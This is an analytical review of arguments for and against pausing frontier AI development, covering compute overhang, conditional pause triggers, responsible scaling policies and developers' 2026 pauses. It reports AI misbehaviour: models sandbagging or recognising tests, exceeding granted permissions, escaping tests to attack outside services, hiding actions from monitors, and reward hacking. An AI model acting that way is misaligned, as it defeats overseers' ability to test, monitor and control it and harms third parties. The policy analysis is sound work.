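The model gives only slight support, because it is very simple. The author spent 33 hours on it, warned that it could be wrong in important ways, and did not count the safety research lost when a takeoff starts earlier. One commenter objected to the fixed size of the investment pool. The commenter thought the model should instead consider the share of the world's AI chips that the largest training run uses, and the number of chips was doubling every couple of years. If developers increase their spending quickly, the reserve of unused chips has less time to grow, so the model underestimates the benefit of increasing spending quickly. Another commenter pointed out that the technology determines the speed of a takeoff only if nobody controls the takeoff, and that a pause might help people gain enough control to go much more slowly than the technology allows.

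### Shifting the curve and stretching it

Calero asked how much time a pause would add at the stage when extra time is most useful. He called this stage a critical window, a range of AI capability that is not yet dangerous but close enough to danger for people to prepare well. In this window, alignment researchers can experiment on models much like the ones they fear, and AI can do much of their work. The window has no clear boundaries, and people may not know when they are in it.

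If developers stop for six months well before the window and then carry on as before, they enter and leave the window six months later and spend the same time in it. Calero argued that in practice the overhang would also make progress unusually fast for a while after the pause, bringing it back towards its old path. If developers were still catching up when they entered the window, they would pass through it faster than with no pause, but this wouldn't happen if they had used up the overhang before then.

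As an invented example, suppose effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year and the window is 1 OOM wide, so crossing it takes 12 months by default. Suppose also that a six-month pause stores up 0.26 OOM, as in the first row of the earlier table, and that developers use it as soon as the pause ends.

| Policy | Time in the window |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 12 months |
| Six-month pause long before the window | 12 months |
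| Six-month pause that ends at the start of the window | about 9 months |
| Six-month pause halfway through the window | about 15 months |
| Growth at half speed throughout the window | 24 months |

In the third row, the jump takes developers a quarter of the way through the window at once, which removes three months. In the fourth, the jump removes the same three months, but the pause adds six because it falls within the window. Only the last policy slows the takeoff substantially, and it has to last two years.

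Calero therefore preferred a slowdown that begins before the window and continues until people have done most of the preparation they can. His example is a limit on training computation that rises every year, but more slowly than developers would like. Such a limit gradually releases some of the overhang. It also lets researchers move on to stronger models once they have learned most of what they can from the current ones, which a complete stop would prevent. He proposed combining caps with taxes, mainly on the computation that companies use for research.

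The overhang still grows under a slowdown, and it makes the limit harder to maintain. As chips and algorithms improve, it costs less to reach the forbidden level, so more people can do it, and those who break the rules gain more. But a five-year slowdown might slow the overhang's growth. Chip makers improve their products partly through experience and large-scale production, so hardware would improve more slowly if AI companies bought fewer chips for several years. Calero thought chips and algorithms would still advance at their usual pace during a six-month pause. He was unsure how strong the effect would be even over five years, because it depends on how chip makers respond to lower demand and on how much the large technology companies have already committed to spend.

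He allowed that a complete pause could still be the right choice if danger appears suddenly at some level of capability, if no early signs show where that level is, or if being closer to it does little to help people prepare. It could also be right if preparation takes so long that even a slow advance would reach the dangerous level first.

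## Should a pause start now or wait for a danger sign?

*How to think about slowing AI* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) argues that the starting date of a pause matters as much as its length if a month spent studying nearly dangerous models is worth several months spent earlier. Stein-Perlman judges slowdowns by four variables: the time before anyone deploys a critical system (one that would cause an existential catastrophe if it were misaligned), the length of crunch time, how safety-conscious the developers of the critical system are, and how inclined developers are to coordinate instead of racing.

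Crunch time is the last period before anyone deploys critical systems, when the models available for study are nearly dangerous. It is much the same as Calero's critical window. Stein-Perlman thought extra time was good in general, and especially in this period.

He gave his reasons in another post, *Slowing AI*. Developers can spend three extra months examining and correcting a critical model only once it exists. Researchers in crunch time also have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of what the critical ones will look like, and governments pay more attention. But he added that many of these advantages depend on people realising how near the critical models are, and that by then the field may be more crowded and events may move much faster.

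In *How to think about slowing AI* he applied the four variables to seven scenarios.

| Scenario | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows equally, as if by magic | Great | It adds time, including crunch time, at almost no cost |
| One careful leading developer slows now | Bad | It falls behind, and less careful developers build the critical system |
| All leading developers slow now | Bad | They burn the lead they would need in order to slow down later |
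| All leading developers slow during crunch time | Great | It adds time when time is most useful |
| Strong global treaty | Great | It stops unsafe development, though it could collapse |
| Strong US regulation | Good | It stops unsafe development in one country, but the frontier may move abroad |
| US moratorium now | Bad | Progress speeds up after a short one, and other countries overtake during a long one |

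Burning a lead means using a head start to slow down and work on safety without being overtaken. A developer can do this only once, so Stein-Perlman argues that a joint slowdown by the leading developers would be bad if it came early but great if it came at crunch time. A slowdown at crunch time is the "surgical pause" discussed in the September debate. Astral Codex Ten noted that a single leading developer could in theory carry one out without anyone else's agreement.

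In most other cases, Stein-Perlman did not think slowing down early used up the chance to slow down later. A law that slows dangerous AI today makes similar laws more likely in future. Some measures also preserve the leading developers' lead. Making computation more expensive slows all developers about equally, and keeping research secret mostly slows those who are behind. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 operations, by contrast, holds back only the leaders while the rest catch up. His objection therefore applies to the pause the Future of Life Institute wanted, but not to every early restriction.

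Stein-Perlman believed in 2023 that crunch time had not begun. He expected people to see it coming about a year ahead, because existing models would by then have nearly dangerous abilities. One reader asked what criteria would mark its start. Another thought it had already started, because the next generation of models might be critical and researchers studying how models work internally were still using ones no larger than GPT-2. Stein-Perlman answered that crunch time meant a period in which alignment research is much more productive, and that this did not seem to have arrived. His definition doesn't specify what a regulator should look for.

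### A pause with a trigger

An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory proposed a conditional pause, which would avoid the need to guess when a pause should start. Regulations would require a developer to stop improving its models' capabilities once a model reached a set level of risk on standard tests, with some room for error. The developer could continue only after giving enough evidence that the harm would not occur. The pause in the March letter, by contrast, was unconditional.

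The researcher compared the conditional pause with four other policies. In the researcher's view, racing to build artificial general intelligence was the worst. Releasing systems, watching for harm and then fixing it was better, and a conditional pause was much better still. A temporary ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 was clearly worse than a conditional pause, and perhaps no better than releasing and fixing. A permanent worldwide ban on progress might be best of all, but the researcher set it aside as politically unrealistic.

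On this account, the resources needed to build a catastrophic system fall by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a problem for a temporary ban. The ban's limit has to fall with them until governments replace the ban with something else or somebody breaks it.

Waiting for a trigger gives safety researchers stronger models to study and lets people learn about misuse from actual releases. The researcher expected far more people to agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system than to agree that any system beyond GPT-4 is very dangerous. A conditional pause also wouldn't require anyone to stop something they are already doing. Clearer evidence of danger should strengthen the will to act, so a later pause would probably last longer.

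The researcher granted, however, that an unconditional pause is easier to explain, which is a big advantage when a campaigner can get only about five words across to the public. It is also harder for companies to game and less likely to come too late.

The researcher suggested a concrete trigger for a pause to show that the risk of stopping too late could be very small. ARC Evals, the testing organisation later renamed METR, had devised twelve tasks to test whether an AI system could replicate and keep itself running without human help. Developers would pause once a system passed ten of them. The researcher expected people to find better tests, but thought even this one was very unlikely to trigger a pause too late "unless you believe in really fast takeoff".

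### Does the trigger work in a fast takeoff?

The commenter who expected a narrow FLOP gap believed in a fairly fast takeoff. They agreed that it made sense to pause at the latest point that was still likely to be safe, but could not see why developers had not already reached it. They argued that once systems smarter than people could make a million copies of themselves across the internet, there would be no safe way to withdraw them.

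The researcher replied that, leaving aside companies that ignored the rules, a conditional pause could fail in only two ways. An AI could escape during training or testing, or it could deliberately do badly on the tests (sandbagging). Both seemed extremely difficult, probably harder than a human in the same position could manage. The chance that an AI could do either before it could pass ten of the twelve tasks was "negligible". The researcher concluded that takeoff speed did not matter, since the pause would begin well before AI could automate 20 per cent of human tasks. Short timelines, if anything, favoured a conditional pause, because it would win support more quickly.

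The commenter answered that the 20 per cent mark was a distraction, because the economy might still look normal when AI became dangerous. This objection is weaker than it may seem, because the trigger depends on tests of the AI itself, not on economic data. The commenter thought it fairly unlikely that a system would pass all the tests in a single leap. The bigger worry was whether testers would have enough power, and enough independence from the companies, to ensure that the results were acted on.

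The commenter then described a third way to fail. After a model reaches the threshold, governments might ban all training runs that use more than a fifth of the computation used to train it. Algorithms would keep improving, so another laboratory, or hobbyists tinkering with models already released, may soon reach the same capability within the limit. A trigger with a large enough safety margin would allow for this, but the commenter asked how anyone could be sure that such a trigger should not have gone off already.

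The researcher preferred to keep testing the strongest models throughout the pause and to tighten the rules as algorithms improved. Developers would also have to withdraw a released model if outsiders made it too capable, so they could not publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, because nobody can recall those once they are out. The researcher said algorithmic progress would erode an unconditional pause too. The commenter accepted that but still preferred an unconditional pause because it gave the largest possible margin. The commenter was nevertheless open to a really well-designed conditional pause, and the researcher thought they roughly agreed about what to do.

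How long a ban would delay a dangerous system depends on takeoff speed. Suppose, as in the commenter's example, that the ban covers all runs larger than a fifth of the run that set off the trigger. To build a dangerous system within that limit, developers would need better algorithms to make up for both the missing factor of five (0.7 OOM) and the gap between the trigger and real danger. The table shows how long this would take at Davidson's rate of 0.4 OOM a year and at three times that rate, which might be possible if AI helps with research.

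| Distance from trigger to danger | Algorithms improve at 0.4 OOM a year | Algorithms improve at 1.2 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM | 3 years | 1 year |
| 1 OOM | 4 years 3 months | 1 year 5 months |
| 2.5 OOM | 8 years | 2 years 8 months |

The researcher was therefore right that a trigger set early enough can go off in time even if takeoff is fast. But takeoff speed still affects how long the pause can last without tighter limits and how often developers must test. If each tested model has an order of magnitude more effective compute than the last, and danger lies half an order of magnitude beyond the trigger, one model can fall just short of the trigger and the next can be well past the danger point. Testing at intervals during training would help, but only if somebody has the authority to stop a run partway through.

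As the commenter said, an earlier start gives a larger margin. If GPT-4 was 2 OOM below the trigger, a ban at its level would have held for five years longer at the slower rate than a ban at the trigger. It would also have started about two years earlier, if effective compute was growing by 1 OOM a year, so the dangerous system would arrive about three years later. Those years would be useful if researchers still have plenty to learn from GPT-4, but largely wasted if most safety work needs stronger models.

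### How long does it take to agree?

David Manheim objected to the researcher's proposal because governments are slow. He thought any restriction was at least a year away, and even a bill passed the next day might not take effect for months or years. Climate treaty talks take a decade or more to convene. Nuclear arms control talks between just two countries take years to start and another three or four to produce a treaty. If governments wait for a danger sign before they begin, a takeoff of a year or two could be over before they finish.

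This is a strong argument against waiting to negotiate, but the researcher wanted to campaign for a conditional pause at once, because it would take time to put in place. Governments could adopt such a rule immediately, and the trigger would determine only when training stopped. Manheim himself proposed a pause that would begin in two years and last until there was a treaty. He guessed that models would set off the remaining alarms within those two years, so a conditional pause might stop developers sooner than his would.

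They still disagreed about whether governments needed to ban all very large models while building the permanent system. Manheim wanted the ban because he did not think anyone could write a clear criterion for when the risk of catastrophe was too high. His reasons were that nobody knew how new capabilities arose and that any criterion involved value judgements. The researcher pointed out that a ban on everything more powerful than GPT-4 is also a criterion for what is too dangerous, and that it tracks danger less closely than a test of what a model can do.

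Another commenter doubted that the will to pause would grow. More capable models are worth more money, so a month's delay will cost more later, and competition between developers will probably get worse. If a future model could automate several more per cent of a country's economy, postponing it would be a visible loss. The researcher replied that fear usually influences policy more than lost growth does, citing the Covid lockdowns, but worried more that governments might come to see powerful AI as essential to national security. Waiting for a danger sign only works if people are willing to pause when it appears, and neither of them had much evidence about whether they would be.

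### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

In autumn 2023 the argument moved to a version of the conditional pause that companies could adopt voluntarily. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer specifies the level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying its models or making them more capable until those protections improve. Anthropic had just published the first such policy. METR expected widespread use of good policies to reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly, but it also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

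Several people who promoted these policies thought that stopping at once would be safer. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, whose wife was Anthropic's president, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if it were all up to him, the world would pause immediately. He put the chance that transformative AI would arrive within a few years at more than 10 per cent, and thought the world could not be ready by then. His pause would cover investment, algorithms and production of the most useful chips as well as training runs. It would end when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk, then start again before the risk rose, in a cycle that might last for decades.

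Karnofsky's reasons bear on when a pause should start. He thought researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from existing models, and that it was hard to rule out a modest increase in scale producing a catastrophically dangerous one. Developers could also make an existing model more dangerous after testing, without training a new one, by giving it better tools or fine-tuning it (training it further). Thieves could do the same with a stolen copy.

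But he was much less sure about the partial pauses that campaigning might produce. He thought a US law against larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until there was a scientific way to bound the risks. He would accept such a law even if it was weakly enforced at first and didn't limit chips. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both opinions with low confidence.

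Responsible scaling policies appealed to him because people who disagreed about the danger could all support them. Someone who thinks catastrophe is far-fetched can still agree to stop if a test shows otherwise. Once people accept that some conditions would justify a pause, they can argue about whether to make those conditions stricter.

Christiano took a similar position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wrote that in an ideal world, the safest course would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He thought a lasting, well-enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce risk more than even very good company policies, but it would have significant drawbacks and seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, since it might lead to faster growth later and push development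 to countries with laxer rules.

*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* estimated that a very good policy, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold, based on the expectation that strong signs of dangerous capabilities would appear before anything catastrophic happened. A commenter on the Alignment Forum called the figure "wild", arguing that how AI turns out depends largely on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, a company may follow its policy, stop for a while and still not find a solution.

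*What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who helped draft the company's policy and called such policies "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into these policies. Even someone who wanted a permanent stop could ask for thresholds that were practically impossible to meet. He expected governments to copy the companies' rules and make them compulsory, since it is easier to regulate a few reckless firms when most have already agreed to a standard.

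A defender of the March letter replied that a company left to pause by itself still faces the competitive pressure that made it race. It will be tempted to avoid pausing, and then to decide too early that the danger has passed. The defender concluded that outsiders should judge whether the company may continue, and that nobody should assume in advance that they will say yes.

Other critics thought the policies were harmful. *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* reports the objection that they relieve the pressure for regulation and shift the burden of proof from the people building AI to the people worried about it. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author named only as Gabe wrote in a post that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards artificial general intelligence should stop, yet publicly promoted a way to continue. As a result,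 they said, people had told them many times that they were a minority voice. They called Christiano's silence the loudest and said that companies were using his policies to "safety-wash" scaling.

Karnofsky and Christiano both stated their views on a pause openly that October, which answers the charge of silence. It also goes too far to call it lying when someone endorses a compromise but wants more. As one reader pointed out, a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. But Leahy and Gabe had identified a real political problem. If legislators hear experts endorse only the compromise, they will probably assume that experts want nothing stricter. Karnofsky saw this risk, and wrote that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. Whether companies' own policies led to regulation or replaced it depended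 on how companies and governments later behaved, which nobody could know in 2023.

### How reliable are the tests?

*Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) criticized the thresholds on more technical grounds, comparing them with practice in other dangerous industries, which begin by stating how much risk is acceptable. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Anthropic's policy listed test results that would require stronger safeguards, but gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was if a model stayed below those thresholds. The post proposed that a group of forecasters and experts in risk management estimate this, including the annual chance of a catastrophic accident before a model's test results trigger the next safety level.

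Christiano roughly estimated a probability of "well over 90%" that Anthropic's threshold was early enough to be triggered before an irreversible catastrophe. But even a failure rate of a few per cent is hundreds of times what the nuclear regulator allows, and for a much worse accident. The comparison is loose, because the regulator's figure is annual and Christiano's is not. It still suggests that a trigger should be set well below the level at which people think danger begins.

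Hubinger distinguished capability tests, which measure whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, from safety tests, which measure whether it would try. He thought testers could make capability tests reliable by training the model to do its best at the task. He admitted that nobody yet had an adequate safety test for models capable of taking over, and he wanted companies to leave an explicit gap in their policies until researchers understood the models' inner workings. If researchers never did, developers would have to stop there.

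One critic answered that even capability tests would miss things, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or connecting it to other software. Hubinger conceded that he had put his claim too strongly, but thought these gains were usually small compared with those from larger training runs. That judgement looks weaker now, since developers went on to build a generation of models around long reasoning. He had a better suggestion for a remedy, which was that a company could keep its strongest model mostly in-house, or share it only with partners whose tools it could also test.

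By 2026 the tests had also begun to run out of hard tasks. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, in hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, and the strongest model it had tested was already at about that limit. Such a test can still trigger a pause if the threshold lies within its range. But once a model passes the top of the range, examiners can't tell how far it exceeds the threshold, so they can't judge how much of the safety margin is left.

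Testers have also found that some models recognise when they are being tested and mention it in their written reasoning. Such a model might behave better during tests or hide what it can do. Recognising a test is much easier than successfully hiding an ability, especially from testers who train the model to do its best, so the researcher's 2023 argument about the trigger still applies, but less strongly. The problem is worse for safety tests, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises reveals little about how it behaves elsewhere. A conditional pause can therefore start on fairly good evidence that a model is capable of harm, but ending it requires evidence that the model would not do harm, which is much harder to get.

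## Have developers paused when they found danger?

In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic promised to stop developing models that became too dangerous, but neither had to that year. In 2026 both companies halted some of their work several times, and Anthropic withdrew the best-known of the promises.

### The promises of 2023

Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable part. Anthropic committed to stop scaling, delay the release of new models, or both, whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Those procedures were grouped into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

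Anthropic's policy defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more computation, so the promise covered more than the size of training runs. The company put off defining the higher levels, a task it compared to "building the airplane while flying it", because they concerned systems that nobody had built.

OpenAI published a first version of its own rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December. The company would score each model's risk after taking safeguards into account. It could release a model only if the score was "medium" or lower, and continue developing it only if the score was "high" or lower. A score of "critical" meant stopping, but OpenAI could continue developing a model with critical abilities if it judged the safeguards good enough to bring the score down to "high".

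Both companies had accepted the principle of a conditional pause, and both had kept the decision for themselves. They could also rewrite the rules.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, in the third version of its policy. Semafor described the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses, and quoted a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and for Risk Reports with external review.

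Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports the company's reasons. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said it had hoped for an industry consensus on risks, which had not formed. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

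This is a serious argument, and the Future of Life Institute used much the same one in 2023 to explain why all developers should stop together. But competitors were also racing when Anthropic made its pledge, and the company stressed at the time that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Anthropic withdrew the pledge because it had come to have too much to lose by stopping, but that is when such a pledge is most useful.

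*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the sceptical personal newsletter Tech Trenches, is equally critical of a later offer from Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same. It calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", since one of the rivals would never slow down.

The episode partly supports both sides of the 2023 dispute over these policies. Hubinger had expected governments to copy the companies' rules, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The critics had expected that a company left to pause by itself would find reasons not to. Anthropic lists three further revisions of the policy between February and the end of May, which suggests that a company can easily change a rule it wrote for itself.

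### The pauses of 2026

A model first learns to predict text, a stage developers call pretraining. It then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it practises tasks in artificial environments, often by writing code and using software tools. Most of the pauses in 2026 concerned RL or testing, when a capable model acts on computers and can do damage before its release.

| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming |
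|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Unwanted actions by a long-running model | Employees' use of that model | Work to correct it | Not stated | New safeguards that catch the earlier failures |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Attack on Hugging Face; signs of critical cyber ability in Astra | RL on the latest models meant for release | Some research under new controls | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
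| OpenAI, same announcement | Same | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | Stricter security and more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Checks on records of earlier tests | Brief for internal tests; not stated for external ones | Better isolation, monitoring and rules for outside testers |
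| Anthropic, same post | Same | Higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Automatic monitoring, and manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs and a ban on internet access |
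| OpenAI, 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Access to GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | Less unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, by its own account | Pretraining of its next model | Safety and security work; existing products | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment |

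OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case closer to a product recall than to a training pause. The company had a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While employees were trying it out, it repeatedly went beyond what they had allowed, in ways that the tests before its internal release had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new safeguards and replayed a small set of the earlier episodes. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged what the safeguards missed to be minor, so the company restored limited access.

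OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two causes for the August pause. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and, by Fortune's (2026) count, four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. Right after the attack, the company had stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then restored that work gradually, giving safety and alignment research priority in the move to more secure systems. Carlsmith had wanted researchers to keep this kind of access during a pause.

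OpenAI's new monitoring continues after the pause and, by the company's estimate, takes about 20 per cent as much computation as the model use it monitors.

Astra is the closest thing to a test of the 2023 promises, because OpenAI slowed its release in response to a measured ability and not only an accident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had previously slowed a release over cyber risks. The delay was short. OpenAI said on 7 August that the model might have critical ability, then confirmed that rating and cleared the model for release in a single post, *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September.

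OpenAI's evidence on this particular risk was fairly good. In a simulation based on the July attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. But OpenAI chose the tests and decided what counted as passing.

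About three weeks later, a research model gained internet access that OpenAI had not meant it to have, and the company paused again, more widely. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The public learned of this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, and repaired the flaws they found.

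The day before, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published their own findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders could therefore partly check whether OpenAI needed to improve its safeguards, but not whether it had improved them enough to resume.

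KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates OpenAI's shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra to 28 September. OpenAI's researchers had objected to how the finished model behaved. The decision is stronger evidence of restraint in one respect, because the company gave up a product it could have sold. But it could still sell the previous version, so shelving the model cost it much less than leaving the market would have.

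### Before the harm or after it?

Most of the pauses began after a model had done something its developer had not allowed. This is a problem for conditional pauses, which depend on tests to detect danger beforehand. After reviewing its own incidents, Anthropic conceded in September that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The summer's incidents were serious, but people could investigate them and change the systems afterwards. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody will be able to correct the decisive failure after it happens, a company that pauses only after incidents will pause too late.

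There are exceptions, mostly at Anthropic. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February it threw away three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month, because employees were producing them faster than anyone could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, and fixed those before returning them to training. In the same period it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic did not describe the freeze as a halt to training, but the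 company disrupted much of its work in response to a warning, before an accident had happened.

These measures did not prevent later incidents, which happened during evaluations, mostly on other organisations' systems. Anthropic admitted that its spring work had not covered evaluations, but it suspects that better environments prevented something worse. To test this, researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems much more readily than Anthropic's released models did. The experiment makes the claim plausible, but it can't show what the released models would have done without the freeze.

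The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November also came before any harm, if the company's account is accurate. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any specific incident prompted the delay and said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. This was also the only pause of the year known to have delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model, the kind of pause most people had in mind in 2023. But it followed a summer of incidents across the industry, so it does not show that a company would have done the same without them.

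### How the pauses compare with the demands of 2023

The Future of Life Institute had called for every key developer to pause for at least six months. OpenAI's two-week pause was about a thirteenth of that length, its September pause about a seventeenth, and Anthropic's six-week pause a little under a quarter. Each company decided on its own, and some frontier work continued during most of the pauses.

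In the earlier illustration, where safety work took 18 months, a six-month pause had roughly a 6 per cent chance of being decisive on Davidson's estimates. By the same method, a six-week pause would have about a 1.4 per cent chance, and a two-week pause about 0.5 per cent. This is a harsh test, because the companies were trying to repair particular, known weaknesses. A short pause can be long enough for that, but it is far too short for research on how to align systems more capable than people, and none of the companies claimed otherwise.

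A week of pause may also delay more progress than it used to. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) mentions a METR study from November that found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast because of help from AI. If so, stopping all work on the models for six weeks would delay as much progress as stopping for nearly twelve weeks would have without that help. But Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of one model, and its researchers could keep improving algorithms during the delay.

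Along with the delay, Anthropic announced another measure that addresses this feedback more directly. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable, although it may use it for safety work. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the newest one would be unavailable for capability research about 15 per cent of the time, and researchers could use the previous one meanwhile. This would slow a takeoff only slightly unless each model was a very large improvement on the last.

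The company had also suspended the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, and moved technical staff to safety and security. One reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that such transfers are costly too, and that people who look only at the six weeks will miss them. But customers would hardly have noticed a pause. The Tech Trenches newsletter noted that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before it went public.

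Anthropic's hold on releasing Mythos may have been the longest of the year. It lasted from February to June, according to the same newsletter. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a good part of a several-month lead because of it.

### Stopping while rivals continue

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He is right if those figures hold, because a company three months ahead would lose half its lead in six weeks if nobody else slowed down. Companies with such short leads are also unlikely to stop for long on their own, and Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

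In the August pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic probably stopped parts of their training at about the same time, before either had announced it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's two-week halt with Anthropic's statement, a few days earlier, that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had kept its higher-risk RL environments closed for several weeks, so it had probably closed some of them before making that statement. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, counted Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to reveal a training pause. OpenAI was at least willing to stop without any public assurance that Anthropic would, though only for a couple of weeks.

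Other developers had similar reasons to stop. KTVU's list of the year's events, published on 1 December, includes break-ins at other companies by models from Google and Meta, but no training pause by either developer. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to Anthropic's November delay by echoing its call for guardrails.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought Anthropic's step went in the right direction but not nearly far enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American company has a lead that long, so in his view none could stop for long enough alone, even if it were willing to give up its whole lead.

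Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for most of this. The Tech Trenches newsletter pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for pretraining or would see the run begin. It did give one reason to believe the delay was real. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" that might hurt its business, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. In January, however, Anthropic alone will decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start.

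## Could a pause be enforced, and could it be ended?

A company that pauses voluntarily binds nobody else and can start again whenever it likes. A government could bind every company in its territory, but the same problem would then arise between countries. If only the careful countries stop, a careless one may build dangerous AI first. Some critics instead fear that a pause strict enough to hold everywhere would be very hard to end.

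### A pause in only some countries

Belrose thought a worldwide pause was highly unlikely, because a country that refused to sign, or signed and kept training in secret, could gain enormous wealth and military power. In the September 2023 debate she therefore described what she expected to happen if the United States and many of its allies paused while other countries did not.

Some developers in the pausing countries would carry on illegally, using computers abroad over the internet. The researchers who cared least about safety would work for foreign laboratories, often remotely. Developers who obeyed the law would exploit its definitions, for instance by keeping a model below the legal limit on parameters (the numbers that make up a model) and using those parameters more efficiently. Governments outside the pause would encourage investment in AI to get ahead during the pause. Safety researchers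 would need official approval for experiments that might also make models more capable, which would slow them down substantially.

She also expected the two groups of countries to become hostile to each other, and thought the pausing countries would be tempted to go to war to stop the others' research. A pause would lose its point once the other countries caught up, even if safety work remained unfinished.

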